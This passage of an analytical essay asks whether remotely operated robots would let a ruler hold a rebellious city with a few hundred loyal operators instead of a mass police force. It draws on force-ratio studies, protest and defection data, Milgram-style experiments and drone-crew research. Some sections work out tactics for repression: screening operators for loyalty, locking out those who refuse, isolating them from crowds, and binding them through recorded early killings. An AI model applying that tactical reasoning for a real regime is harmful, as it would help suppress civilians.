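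Biletskyi's figure is about staff, but only those at the front. If 300 of 1,000 infantrymen can leave the trenches but 200 of them become operators, van drivers and mechanics, the army needs only 100 fewer people. The forecast, as the Lowy Institute reports it, includes neither a calculation nor the number of people needed to work on the robots. Biletskyi commands the corps that includes the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the most enthusiastic users of ground robots, so he knows the subject better than almost anyone but also has reasons to be optimistic.

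Forecasts like this have a poor record. *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay on the role of people in unmanned war, notes that a British intelligence analyst predicted in 2017 that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025, which did not happen. An American general suggested in 2014 that robots could replace a quarter of US troops by 2030, and that deadline is now close. The US Army has since created a new job, the "robotics technician". The Special Forces' training chief thinks armies with autonomous machines need more than pilots and mechanics (Tucker, 2026, *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*).

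### Where the rule of 20 per 1,000 comes from

To estimate how many enforcers robots could save in a city, we need to know how many it would take without them. Military planners often use 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. The figure goes back to *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995) by James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND. He argued that the force needed to keep order depends mainly on the size of the population, not the number of rebels, because most of the force protects and controls ordinary people. He compared the numbers of soldiers and police in several places.

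| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| American police in ordinary times | 2.3 |
| US constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 |
| Punjab, India, during the Sikh insurgency | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 |

Quinlivan called these cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and warned that they didn't all end in success. But people came to treat the top of his range as a requirement. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) says that he concluded from 13 cases that success took 20 troops per 1,000 people. Quinlivan applied the ratio to Iraq before the 2003 invasion and got a figure of 500,000 foreign troops. In 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps put force densities into their counterinsurgency manual, according to IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon.

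The number depends heavily on who is counted. For Malaya, Quinlivan counted about 111,000 full-time soldiers and police in a population of 5.5 million. The British also had a part-time Home Guard of 210,000, though not all of them were armed or active. Including the Home Guard raises the ratio from 20 to 58 per 1,000 people.

The foreword to McGrath (2006), *Boots on the Ground*, a US Army study of troop numbers, also says that the figure rests on "some questionable assumptions" and warns that averages can mislead. Moore (2013), in *Counterinsurgency force ratio*, describes several "plug-and-play" equations of this kind, and explains that planners base force size on population partly because nobody can count the insurgents. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that the number needed depends on the strategy, and that protecting or coercing a whole population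 takes more people than going after the rebels. It also finds that campaigns at home differ from those abroad, which matters here because a ruler would be policing his own country.

So 20 per 1,000 is a reasonable guess for a city in revolt, but it is far too many for a quiet one.

### A city of one million

Suppose a ruler wants to hold a rebellious city of one million people. At 20 enforcers per 1,000 residents, he needs 20,000. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person can spend about 34 of them at the post. If the whole force stands guard or patrols, it can fill about 4,000 posts.

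The ruler now puts a robot at each post. The number of operators depends on the operator ratio:

- At 1:1 he needs 4,000 operators on duty, and 20,000 on the payroll.
- At 1:4 he needs 1,000 on duty, and 5,000 on the payroll.
- At 1:40 he needs 100 on duty, and 500 on the payroll.

Robots break down and have to recharge, so the ruler buys 6,000 to keep 4,000 working. At one technician for every ten robots, he needs 600 technicians. The number of operators he needs is 20,000 divided by the number of robots per operator. The two groups are equal at about one operator to 33 robots, and at 1:40 there are more technicians than operators.

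He also needs people on the spot, because robots can't yet arrest anyone who resists. Suppose he keeps 50 arrest teams of six officers on duty, one team for every 20,000 residents. Keeping each position staffed takes five people, so the teams need 1,500 officers. Fifty vans with a crew of two, to move robots around and collect broken ones, need another 500 people. Sixty guard posts at the depots and control rooms need 300 more.

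| | 1:1 | 1:4 | 1:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 20,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Technicians | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Arrest teams | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Transport and recovery | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Guards | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 22,900 | 7,900 | 3,400 |

At 1:1 the ruler needs more people than he started with. At 1:4 he needs about 60 percent fewer, and at 1:40 about 83 percent fewer. The 1:40 force of 3,400 is 3.4 people for every 1,000 residents, close to the 3.1 that Quinlivan gives for American police departments, including civilian staff. If the robots were as useful as the officers they replaced, the ruler could control a city in revolt with about as many people as an American city of the same size employs for ordinary policing.

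It is very doubtful that one robot can replace one officer, since a robot that can only watch and shout can't do an officer's job. If it takes two robots to do that job, the ruler needs twice as many operators, technicians and recovery crews. The total at 1:4 then rises to 14,000, and most of the saving disappears.

### Changing the assumptions

Once each operator can run 40 robots, better software does little to reduce the total number of people needed. If each operator could run 400, the ruler would need 50 operators instead of 500, but the total would fall only from 3,400 to 2,950. Buying robots that seldom break would reduce the total more.

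The number of technicians is the least certain part of the estimate. Technicians start to outnumber operators at about 1:17 if each looks after five robots, and at about 1:67 if each looks after 20. Reapers need more than 13 maintainers per aircraft, and at that rate 6,000 robots would need about 80,000. A wheeled patrol robot should need far fewer, because it is much simpler than an aircraft and can safely break down in the street. But protesters will damage robots on purpose, and a technician who can look after ten in a quiet month may not keep up with five during a riot. The number of technicians also affects who could halt the force by walking out.

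Five people per post may be too few for operators. If each operator post needs ten, as the Air Force's pilot posts do, the total rises from 7,900 to 12,900 with one operator for every four robots, but only from 3,400 to 3,900 with one for every 40. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock for every 40 robots would add another 500 people.

A less rebellious city would need fewer robots. At Punjab's 5.7 per 1,000, the ruler would start with 5,700 enforcers and 1,140 posts. At 1:40 he would need about 140 operators and 170 technicians. If he kept the same arrest teams, they would still take 1,500 officers, so more than half of his force would be making arrests in person.

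If hostile crowds forced each operator in the rebellious city to drive only one robot at a time, calling in all 500 operators would get only 500 of the 4,000 robots working properly, with no one left to take over when the operators needed sleep.

Arrests could use up the savings just as quickly. Fifty teams might be able to pick up a few organisers each night, but rounding up thousands of people in a week might take 200 teams, or 6,000 officers. The ruler's total at 1:40 would then go from 3,400 back up to 7,900, not counting guards for the prisoners.

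## Why might a few operators be easier to keep loyal than a mass force?

The two best reasons to expect more loyalty from a small cadre are that a ruler can choose 500 operators much more carefully than 20,000 police officers, and can replace an operator who refuses without losing a weapon. Distance probably also makes people more willing to hurt others, but having a supervisor in the room may matter more, and many drone crews find killing upsetting even from another continent. No small remote force is known to have faced a mass uprising at home, so the evidence comes from soldiers, volunteers in experiments, and drone crews who killed foreigners.

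### How often armies refuse

*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) examines 40 uprisings between 1946 and 2014. In each, mostly peaceful protesters wanted a dictator gone, the police couldn't contain them, and the dictator needed the army. The table shows what the army did first and how often the ruler fell.

| What the army did | Uprisings | Ruler gone within a year |
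|---|---|---|
| Attacked the protesters | 19 | 12 |
| Refused to attack, or backed the protesters | 15 | 13 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 |

Armies let the ruler down in 21 cases and obeyed orders to attack in 19. He stayed in power through the year in only 2 of the 21, compared with 7 of the 19. Obedient soldiers therefore seem to help a great deal, but most of the rulers who had them still fell. In Poland in 1970, for example, the army and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising, but the party leader's own colleagues then pushed him out, which obedient robot operators would not have prevented.

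*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) examined a larger set of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Large-scale defection by the security forces raised a nonviolent campaign's odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures, 46-fold. If campaigns without defections succeeded once for every four failures, or 20 percent of the time, campaigns with defections would succeed 46 times for every four failures, or 92 percent of the time.

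The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Stephan and Chenoweth also warn that they can't establish cause and effect, because their data don't show what happened first. Soldiers may abandon a ruler because he is already losing. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defection.

An army can bring a ruler down without changing sides. In 1989 the armies of Czechoslovakia and East Germany stayed in their barracks, and both governments fell.

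Two recent uprisings followed a similar course. In Bangladesh, security forces killed hundreds of people in July and early August 2024. Army commanders then decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India the next day. In Nepal, police shot dead 19 protesters on 8 September 2025. The prime minister resigned the following day as crowds burned government buildings, and the army took control of the streets only that night.

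Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina, lost power after the commander of a single army unit turned against him. On 11 October 2025 Colonel Michael Randrianirina, who led the unit Capsat, called on camera for the security forces to stop repressing protesters, according to allAfrica's *Un an après, le basculement du 11 octobre 2025* (2026). Rajoelina left on a French military aircraft the next day, after 18 days of protests. allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026) reports that the army then made Randrianirina president.

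China's army fired on protesters in 1989, but only at the second attempt. In May, residents of Beijing surrounded army trucks and argued with the soldiers, and the troops pulled back. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, refused to lead it into the city, so the leadership removed him and sent it in anyway. In June, soldiers with tanks killed hundreds of unarmed protesters. As Croissant and colleagues note, there were isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators, but no intact unit joined them.

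China's leaders could overcome these refusals because they had other generals and units. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, also found elite units that would attack protesters in 2011, although many soldiers later deserted and the country fell into civil war. Rulers have long picked a reliable few for such work, and robots would let those few do more of it.

Senior officers probably matter more than rank-and-file soldiers in these decisions. *Dictators' endgames*, a book about the same 40 uprisings, attributes the outcomes to military leaders' strategic calculations. If that is right, making ordinary enforcers more obedient would have done little to help Hasina or Rajoelina. A remote force would help such rulers only if it let them do without the generals or choose better ones.

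### Why a ruler can pay a small coalition more

Rulers usually have to buy loyalty. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed, explains why each loyal person gets more when a ruler needs fewer of them. Roff applied the theory to autonomous weapons in a post on Duck of Minerva.

The selectorate consists of everyone who could have a say in keeping a ruler in power, and his winning coalition is part of it. He can spend money on public goods such as roads, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards such as cash and cars, which he can give to his coalition alone. With $100 million a year for private rewards, he can give $5,000 each to a coalition of 20,000 people or $200,000 each to a coalition of 500.

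The members of a small coalition also risk more by changing sides. A rival who took over the robots would also need only 500 operators, and he might choose them from 20,000 qualified people. If he chose at random, an operator who had helped him would have a 2.5 percent chance (500 / 20,000) of keeping the well-paid post. If he needed all 20,000, every defector would have a post. He could promise posts to those who helped him, but he might break the promise once in power.

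The second part of this argument fits robot operators less well than party officials. Operators need training, so a new ruler would want to keep those who already knew the system, and they could change sides with less fear of losing their jobs. Operators are also only part of a ruler's coalition. A ruler who replaced his riot police with robots would still have to reward his ministers and the businessmen who fund him.

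### Gartzke's argument about cheap repression

Robots might also make rulers care less about being popular. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) argues that an occupier needs a lot of people to control a hostile population, and that this need helped end European colonialism and led powerful states to work through local dictators instead. Expensive weapons didn't change this, because "heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control". Cheap ground robots could do the patrols, and an occupier might even run them from home.

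A government could use the same robots on its own citizens. Gartzke thinks democracy spread partly because coercing a large population became more expensive than governing by consent, and partly because factory owners needed workers. He says military automation makes coercion cheaper and gives governments less reason to cultivate popular loyalty. He calls this part of his argument highly speculative.

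In *Democracy and Robots*, a set of slides, Gartzke argues that a government can take wealth by force, share it with its winning coalition and repress everyone else, but won't do so if repression costs more than it brings in. Suppose it could take $100 million a year from a mining region, but the soldiers needed to hold the region down would cost $150 million. It would do better to bargain with the miners. If robots cut the cost to $60 million, repression would make a profit of $40 million.

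He makes an exception for knowledge work, which governments can't extract by force and have to encourage with rewards. If the region wrote software instead, its engineers could emigrate or stop having good ideas. The government might then be able to take only $20 million, so repression would lose money even with robots.

This exception protects people only while the government needs them for mental work. An oil state could repress its population without losing much income, and any state could treat its engineers well and its miners badly. If software took over most of their work, the engineers would lose their protection too.

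Gartzke's argument also depends on robots being cheaper. In the earlier example of a city of one million, the ruler would need more people than he would without robots if each operator ran only one. If each ran 40, he would need 500 operators instead of 20,000 enforcers, and he could be much choosier about whom he hired.

### Choosing 500 people instead of 20,000

Suppose 100,000 people are willing to join the ruler's force, and 2,000 of them would fire on a crowd without hesitation. If the ruler needs 20,000 enforcers, at least 18,000 of them will be people who might hesitate, but if the ruler needs only 500, all of them could in principle come from the 2,000.

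A ruler who wants 500 reliable operators first has to find them. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 candidates are reliable, and he has a loyalty test that 90 percent of the reliable people pass, but so do 10 percent of the others. Then 1,800 reliable people pass, along with 9,800 unreliable ones. If he picks his 500 at random from those who pass, he can expect fewer than one in six to be reliable.

But because he needs only a few people, he can keep testing. After three such tests, 1,458 reliable people and 98 unreliable ones remain. If he picks his 500 operators from this group, 94 percent should be reliable and about 30 people unreliable. He couldn't build a mass force this way, because only 11,600 people pass even the first test.

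The calculation assumes that each test catches different liars. Somebody who can fake enthusiasm in one interview can probably fake it in the next, so the real cadre would be less loyal than calculated. The ruler could learn more from how people have behaved and, for example, promote those who have already beaten protesters.

Operators also have to be good at the job. If only one in five of the 1,556 people who passed all three tests could learn to run 40 robots, the ruler would have about 310 operators and would have to fill the other 190 posts with less loyal people. He could select his operators strictly, but not everyone else he needs. The force in the city example totaled 3,400, including 600 technicians and 1,500 officers to make arrests.

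The advantage shrinks quickly if each operator can run fewer robots. If each can run only four, the ruler needs 5,000 operators and would have to go back to people who had passed only one test.

### What higher pay can buy

High pay looks like an easy way to strengthen loyalty in a small force. Employing 20,000 enforcers at $10,000 each per year costs $200 million. The same money would pay 500 operators $400,000 each.

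But the ruler has to pay for the robots and the other staff too. If each of the 6,000 robots costs $50,000 and lasts five years, the robots cost $60 million a year. The remaining $140 million gives the 3,400 people in the force about $41,000 each. That is still four times the old salary, and more than enough to make people afraid of losing their jobs.

High pay may do less to make operators willing to shoot. It attracts people who want money, and they may be among the first to leave when the ruler seems likely to lose, since their savings would let them live abroad. A small cadre is also cheaper for a rival to bribe. The ruler might also need some of the extra money just to fill the posts. The US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough drone pilots, even though the job didn't involve attacking Americans.

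### Recording every command

Stored video and commands would help a ruler catch operators who only pretend to obey. Suppose most operators decline 5 percent of requests to use force because the video is unclear. An operator who declines 30 percent will stand out after a hundred requests, even if each refusal has a believable excuse.

People can still avoid a task before the recording starts. Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer, interviewed more than 100 drone pilots and sensor operators who had killed people remotely. *Distance in War* (Campo, 2015) reports that 4 percent disliked killing so much that they took steps to avoid it. Half of them told their leaders, who moved them away from likely strikes, and the other half secretly avoided situations where they might have to kill. An operator in a police control room could similarly swap shifts or call in sick on the day of a big march.

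Recordings could also make operators less obedient. If the ruler fell, a court would have video of what each operator had done, labeled with his name and the time. An operator who thought the ruler was safe could ignore this, but one who expected him to fall within weeks would have a strong reason to stop shooting, or to fight to the end if the existing recordings were enough to convict him.

### Locking out an operator who refuses

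If 2,000 of the 20,000 enforcers in the city example defect with their rifles, the ruler has 18,000 men left and 2,000 armed enemies. If 50 of his 500 operators refuse orders, a supervisor can cancel their passwords and give their robots to other operators. The ruler still has 450 operators and all his robots, and the 50 who refused are unarmed.

This seems to be the strongest of the mechanisms, because it makes refusal less damaging without requiring anyone to become more obedient. On a quiet night, with one operator for every 40 robots, about 100 operators run 4,000 robots. If ten walk out, the other 90 can take 44 or 45 robots each until replacements arrive.

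Locking out operators who refuse orders works less well in a riot, when each operator may be able to handle only one robot. Every refusal then leaves a robot idle until the ruler finds a substitute. Lockouts also don't help against operators who appear to cooperate but always aim slightly too high. And they give great power to whoever controls the passwords, since that person could lock out the ruler's most loyal operators too.

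### Keeping soldiers and crowds apart

Protesters often try to win soldiers over in person. Croissant and colleagues write that in Tunisia in early 2011, smiling troops climbed out of their armoured vehicles and took pictures with demonstrators. President Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali soon went into exile. In Beijing in May 1989, people argued with soldiers stuck in trucks, which helped stop the army for about two weeks.

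It is hard to know how much fraternisation changes soldiers' minds, because troops who already expect to refuse orders are more likely to pose for a photograph with protesters. In Tunisia, the army as a whole was also signalling that it backed the protesters. In Beijing, the conversations delayed the attack but didn't prevent it. Soldiers still learned things from them that their officers would not have told them, such as who the protesters were and what they wanted.

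A protester can't offer a cigarette to an operator in a guarded building. She can speak into the robot's microphone, but the operator's superiors can turn the sound off. The ruler can also assign operators to cities where they know nobody. Rulers have long sent troops from one province to repress people in another, but moving troops takes days, while an operator can switch to a robot on the other side of the country in seconds.

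Operators would still meet people outside work unless the ruler confined them to the compound. Soldiers in a barracks may hear little from home during a crisis, but an operator who goes home after each shift may learn that his sister was in the crowd.

Operators who are out of danger have one less reason to refuse orders, but fear also makes people fight. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that soldiers are less likely to change sides when their opponents threaten their lives. If so, an attack on a robot would do less to strengthen its operator's loyalty than an attack on a policeman would do to strengthen his. Their own test doesn't clearly support the idea, since security forces were not significantly more likely to defect when facing nonviolent campaigns than violent ones. But Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) report in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* that nonviolent tactics are much more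 likely to lead to defection.

Operators' safety may not last. Gartzke expects an enemy who finds only machines on the battlefield to attack leaders, supply lines and civilians instead. Rebels facing police robots might look for the operators' home addresses. That would give operators a reason to quit, but it might also make them hate the rebels.

### How distance changed obedience in Milgram's experiments

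In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran a series of experiments in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was usually an actor, and the shocks were fake. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the results from the different versions. The table shows how many volunteers continued to the maximum.

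| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in another room, crying out | 25 of 40 (63%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Volunteer holds learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Somebody else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (93%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Experimenter leaves after explaining the task | 9 of 40 (23%) |
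| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other "teachers" refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |

In the last five versions, the learner was in another room and cried out.

In Milgram's obedience experiments, moving the learner, who appeared to receive the shocks, out of the room raised obedience from 40 to 63 percent. Sending the experimenter away lowered it from 63 to 23 percent, so distance from the person giving orders mattered at least as much as distance from the victim. A riot policeman faces his victim and may have lost sight of his sergeant. In a control room, the operator would be far from the victims and close to a supervisor, which would give a ruler both advantages.

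The version with two rebellious colleagues suggests that seating operators together, so that a supervisor can watch them, is risky for the ruler because they can also see one another refuse. The ruler could put them in separate booths, or lock out anyone who objects before the others notice.

Dividing the work may also make people more compliant. In Milgram's obedience experiments, almost all volunteers continued when they only read out the questions and someone else gave the shocks. Similarly, one operator might drive the robot while another selects a target and a third approves the shot. The driver might then feel less responsible, but the ruler would still need someone willing to approve the shot.

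The groups were small, and the results for a silent learner and a crying one differed by one person. Haslam and colleagues therefore combined the results of 21 versions of the experiment, which had 740 volunteers in total. They found that distance from the learner and distance from the experimenter were each linked to obedience, after allowing for the other differences between versions.

Combining them doesn't solve every problem, because Milgram tested the effect of distance only on men and ran the versions at different times, as Tomasz Grzyb, a psychologist who studies obedience, points out in Medical Xpress (2024). *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports a newer experiment, which suggests that this kind of obedience has not disappeared. In one group, 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. Milgram's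 switches went up to 450, so the result doesn't show how many would have continued that far.

### Killing ladybugs by video

Some of Milgram's volunteers couldn't see the learner at all, whereas a robot operator would see people on video. Abraham Rutchick and his colleagues tested killing by video in 2017, using insects. They showed students a black box with a conveyor belt and told them that it ground up ladybugs. Each student received ten ladybugs in clear capsules and was told to kill at least two. The machine was fake, and the ladybugs survived.

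Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes a study in which 317 students operated a machine for killing ladybugs. Some sat about two feet from the machine, while others used it from another room and watched by video. The remote group killed more ladybugs. The researchers told some of that group that the machine was nearby and others that it was on the far side of the country, but this made no significant difference. A ruler may therefore be able to make operators more willing to kill by putting them behind a screen, even if they are only a street away from their targets.

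Participants who killed more also reported fewer negative emotions about it, according to the university's own account, CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017). Killing may have become easier with practice, or some students may have killed more because they minded it less.

Nobody ordered the students to kill more than two, so the experiment measures willingness rather than obedience. People also often kill insects without much thought, though they may spare ladybugs. Rutchick hoped the result would prompt discussion of remote killing, but it is too weak to support a prediction about police.

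### Drone crews who watch the people they kill

Drone crews are much better evidence, because they have killed real people on orders. In Campo's interviews, 94 percent described some psychological response to their first kill, whether in their emotions, thinking or relations with others. Nearly three quarters had an emotional response. About a third felt negative emotions, and some felt both proud and sorry about the same strike. All the interviewees rejected the comparison with a video game.

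One reason is that a drone's camera brings the target close. In *Drone Pilots*, Rauch and Ansari study diaries by US drone personnel and use "distanciated intimacy" for the closeness that crews feel to people they see only on a screen. One of Campo's interviewees zoomed in on a man he had killed and felt his own heart pounding. Days later he started thinking about the man's child growing up without a father, and after about two weeks he broke down and sought help. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which draws on interviews with French crews, calls it a myth that distance makes operators indifferent.

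Studies differ on how often this leads to lasting illness. *Drone Personnel* (2017) compares several from the US Air Force. In one, 5 percent of 670 drone pilots had symptoms that put them at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 1 percent of 751 pilots of crewed aircraft. Another found no significant difference in diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. A third found that 4.3 percent of 1,084 drone operators had clinically significant symptoms.

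Ground troops generally have higher rates of PTSD than drone operators. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, cite a PTSD rate of 8.2 percent within two years among US Army drone operators, against 10 to 18 percent for deployed combat troops. They also report that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt than those who only watch. The rate for operators may be too low, because some definitions of PTSD require a direct threat to the patient. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, found that 41 Israeli operators had average depression and anxiety scores well below the level for a diagnosis. Several of the researchers worked for the Israeli military, so the operators may have been reluctant to admit weakness.

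It matters more to a ruler whether upset operators keep shooting, and most do. One of Campo's interviewees said he would rather not strike again but would "do it if required". Illness at these rates would remove perhaps 20 to 40 people from a cadre of 500. The regime would need to recruit replacements, but the losses would not threaten it.

Many crews pushed back against particular orders. Twenty-two of Campo's interviewees described being told to strike when something felt wrong. They delayed, gathered more information, and recommended or demanded another course of action. They believe they prevented civilian casualties, though Campo had no independent check on this. These people had already shown they would kill, so their objections were more about the choice of target than about killing itself. A ruler who ordered operators to fire on an unarmed crowd might hear such objections constantly.

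### How far this carries over to a control room

Milgram's volunteers risked neither their careers nor prison by refusing. They believed they were helping science, and they had only one session to think about their actions. A ruler's operators would know that he could punish them and that they would have to do the same thing again the next day. The experiments are therefore useful for judging which conditions raise obedience, but their percentages are a poor guide to how many operators would fire.

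Drone crews are a closer comparison, but a Reaper crew may follow one man for days, while someone operating a robot in a riot might see a face for two seconds before firing. The robot's operator would have less time to start thinking about the target's children. Operators who patrolled the same streets every day could get to know the people there, so a ruler who feared this might keep moving them to new districts.

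American crews also killed foreigners, often to protect American soldiers. In Campo's interviews, crews responded most emotionally to the safety of friendly troops on the ground, and they commonly felt good about a strike because it had helped those troops. If robots replaced the police in the square, an operator would have no comrades there to save. He would be shooting fellow citizens to protect a machine or a ruler he had never met.

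If 4 percent of a cadre of 500 tried to avoid killing, as in Campo's group, the ruler would have to replace 20 people. If a fifth challenged an order, as 22 of Campo's interviewees did, he would face about 100 objectors. Campo interviewed only people who had already killed, so he missed anyone who had refused from the start. Orders to attack compatriots would also probably meet more resistance than orders to attack foreign fighters. On the other hand, a ruler would choose crews who were willing to shoot his opponents, whereas the US Air Force didn't select its crews for willingness to shoot Americans.

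## Whom would a ruler with remote enforcers still depend on?

A ruler with remote enforcers would still depend on his operators, the technicians and software administrators who keep the machines running, and whoever owns the control link. Each of these groups is much smaller than a police force, so a few people can do far more damage by refusing to cooperate. The link's owner can do the most damage. In 2026, one American company stopped providing satellite service to Russian troops in February and to fast Ukrainian drones in October.

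### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a finding that coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Rulers respond with coup-proofing, which means making it harder for the armed forces to seize power. They set up rival guard units, appoint commanders from their own ethnic group or, like Muammar Gaddafi in Libya, deliberately keep the army weak.

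McMahon and Slantchev think the usual account of the dilemma leaves something out, because soldiers who overthrow a ruler inherit his enemies. Their model has a ruler, a general and a threat, which can be a foreign army or a rebellion at home. The general's chance of winning a fight is

S / (S + O)

S is the strength of his force and O is the strength of his opponent. Suppose the general's force has a strength of 4 and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. The general would win a coup 4/5, or 80 percent, of the time, but he would then also have to beat the threat. Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, his present job is worth 0.25, and death or prison is worth 0. Attempting a coup subtracts 0.30 from his result, whether or not it works.

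| | Weak threat (strength 1) | Strong threat (strength 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the threat | 80% | 50% |
| Value of staying loyal | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| Value of a coup | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10 |

In this model, the general stages a coup if the rebel threat is weak and stays loyal if it is strong. A ruler who knows how strong the threat is can always keep his force loyal, although he may have to make it weaker than he would like. Coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. For example, a ruler who overestimates the rebels may give the general a force that is more useful for staging a coup than for fighting them.

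Robots could narrow this gap in knowledge, because the ruler could watch the same video as his operators. But with 4,000 robots on duty, he would see only a tiny sample, and somebody else would probably choose it.

A ruler with robots could also change the strength of his force from day to day. McMahon and Slantchev point out that an army built to face a grave threat may become dangerous to the ruler when the threat suddenly ends, and it is hard to take back its tanks. A ruler could unlock his robots' weapons when a revolt began and lock them again when it was over, but he would then have to fear whoever controlled the lock.

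The argument that threats induce loyalty is weaker if protesters only want the ruler gone. McMahon and Slantchev assume that the threat outlasts the coup, as the Tuareg rebellion did after Mali's army overthrew the president in 2012. But if the crowd would go home once the ruler left, operators who removed him would have nothing more to fear from it. In the example with the strong threat, the value of a coup would rise from 0.10 to 0.50, four times the value of staying loyal. Something like this happened in Madagascar, where the colonel who sided with the protesters became president.

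### Could a few operators stage a coup?

In the earlier example of a city of one million people, a cadre of 500 operators replaced 20,000 enforcers, and each operator on duty ran 40 robots. If the 20,000 had served in platoons of 40, they would also have had 500 platoon commanders, so a plotter would have about as many people to choose from in either force. But an operator who joins a coup can use his robots without having to persuade 40 men to follow him, as a platoon commander would. Twenty of the 100 operators on duty would control 800 robots, a fifth of the force.

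Twenty people can also keep a secret more easily than 200. If each person the plotter approaches has a 2 percent chance of informing on him, a plot with 20 people has a 67 percent chance (0.98^20) of staying secret. With 200 people, the chance would be about 2 percent.

But the ruler can watch a small cadre much more closely. If he read the operators' messages and paid them well to inform on one another, the chance of exposure might rise to 10 percent per person. The plot would then have only a 12 percent chance of staying secret.

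Operators would also have trouble holding on to power by themselves. Their robots could surround the palace or blow it up, but somebody would have to arrest the ministers and occupy the television station in person. A supervisor could also lock them out within minutes, unless the people who managed the passwords had joined the plot.

A cautious ruler could split the robots between two control rooms whose crews distrust each other, much as dictators have long kept two armies. Neither crew could seize the city without fighting the other's 2,000 robots. But the ruler would need two sets of supervisors and administrators, and in a revolt each crew might hold its robots back to guard against the other.

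### Doing nothing while the ruler falls

Operators can bring down a ruler without staging a coup. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that armies can be disloyal either by seizing power or by standing aside while an uprising or rebellion succeeds. On this view, dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact. An officer who expects to keep his career under the next government has little reason to kill to protect the current ruler. Paine concludes that a competent army will fight for the ruler only against a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime's elite.

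For a ruler with a small cadre, operators who wait to see who wins are a bigger problem than the risk of a coup. If the robots need permission to fire, each operator can hesitate a little longer than usual without having to organise anything. The next government would probably keep trained operators, so they can wait without expecting to lose their jobs.

The ruler could try to ensure that his operators would be in danger if he lost power. He might order each of them to shoot someone early on, and keep the recordings. He could also recruit from a minority that expects revenge if he falls. The opposition could respond by promising the operators an amnesty, which would be easier to offer to 500 people than to 20,000. Whether the operators believed the promise would depend on how much violence they had already committed.

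### What Israel's reservists achieved in 2023

In 2023 Israeli pilots and drone operators showed that a small skilled group can openly threaten to withhold force. Benjamin Netanyahu's government wanted to curb the Supreme Court's powers, and hundreds of thousands of people protested. In March, 37 pilots and navigators from an F-15 fighter squadron said they would skip a day of training, according to The New Arab's *Israeli reserve pilots ditch drill in protest at judicial overhaul*.

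In July, 1,142 air force reservists said they would stop volunteering if parliament passed the first part of the plan. They included 235 fighter pilots and 173 drone operators, The New Arab reported. Air force veterans quoted by Cyprus Mail (2023) said volunteers like these made up about half the crews on combat missions. By the next day, about 10,000 reservists from across the armed forces had made the same threat. These included more than 500 pilots and 500 elite intelligence personnel, according to Porat (2023) in *Israeli army moves to centre-stage in judicial reform controversy*.

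Parliament passed the law anyway on 24 July, two days after the larger group's letters. The reservists had more success in the spring. Netanyahu dismissed his defence minister in March for warning that the dispute was harming the army, then suspended the whole plan a day later. But a general strike had closed the main airport by then, so we cannot tell how much the pilots contributed. The Supreme Court struck down the July law in January 2024.

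The reservists' threat to refuse duty lost its force on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked and protest groups told their members to report. McMahon and Slantchev would expect this, since a grave danger to the country gave the reservists a reason to fight whatever they thought of the government.

Israel's reservists were volunteers in a democracy and could stop volunteering without breaking the law, whereas a dictator's full-time operators, working in a guarded compound, could go to prison for refusing to serve. But the reservists were threatening to leave their own families less well defended, which must have made many of them reluctant to follow through. Operators who refused to fire on a crowd would not have that worry. The episode is better evidence that skilled crews can organise quickly and get a government's attention than that they can make it give way.

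### Loyal operators or good ones?

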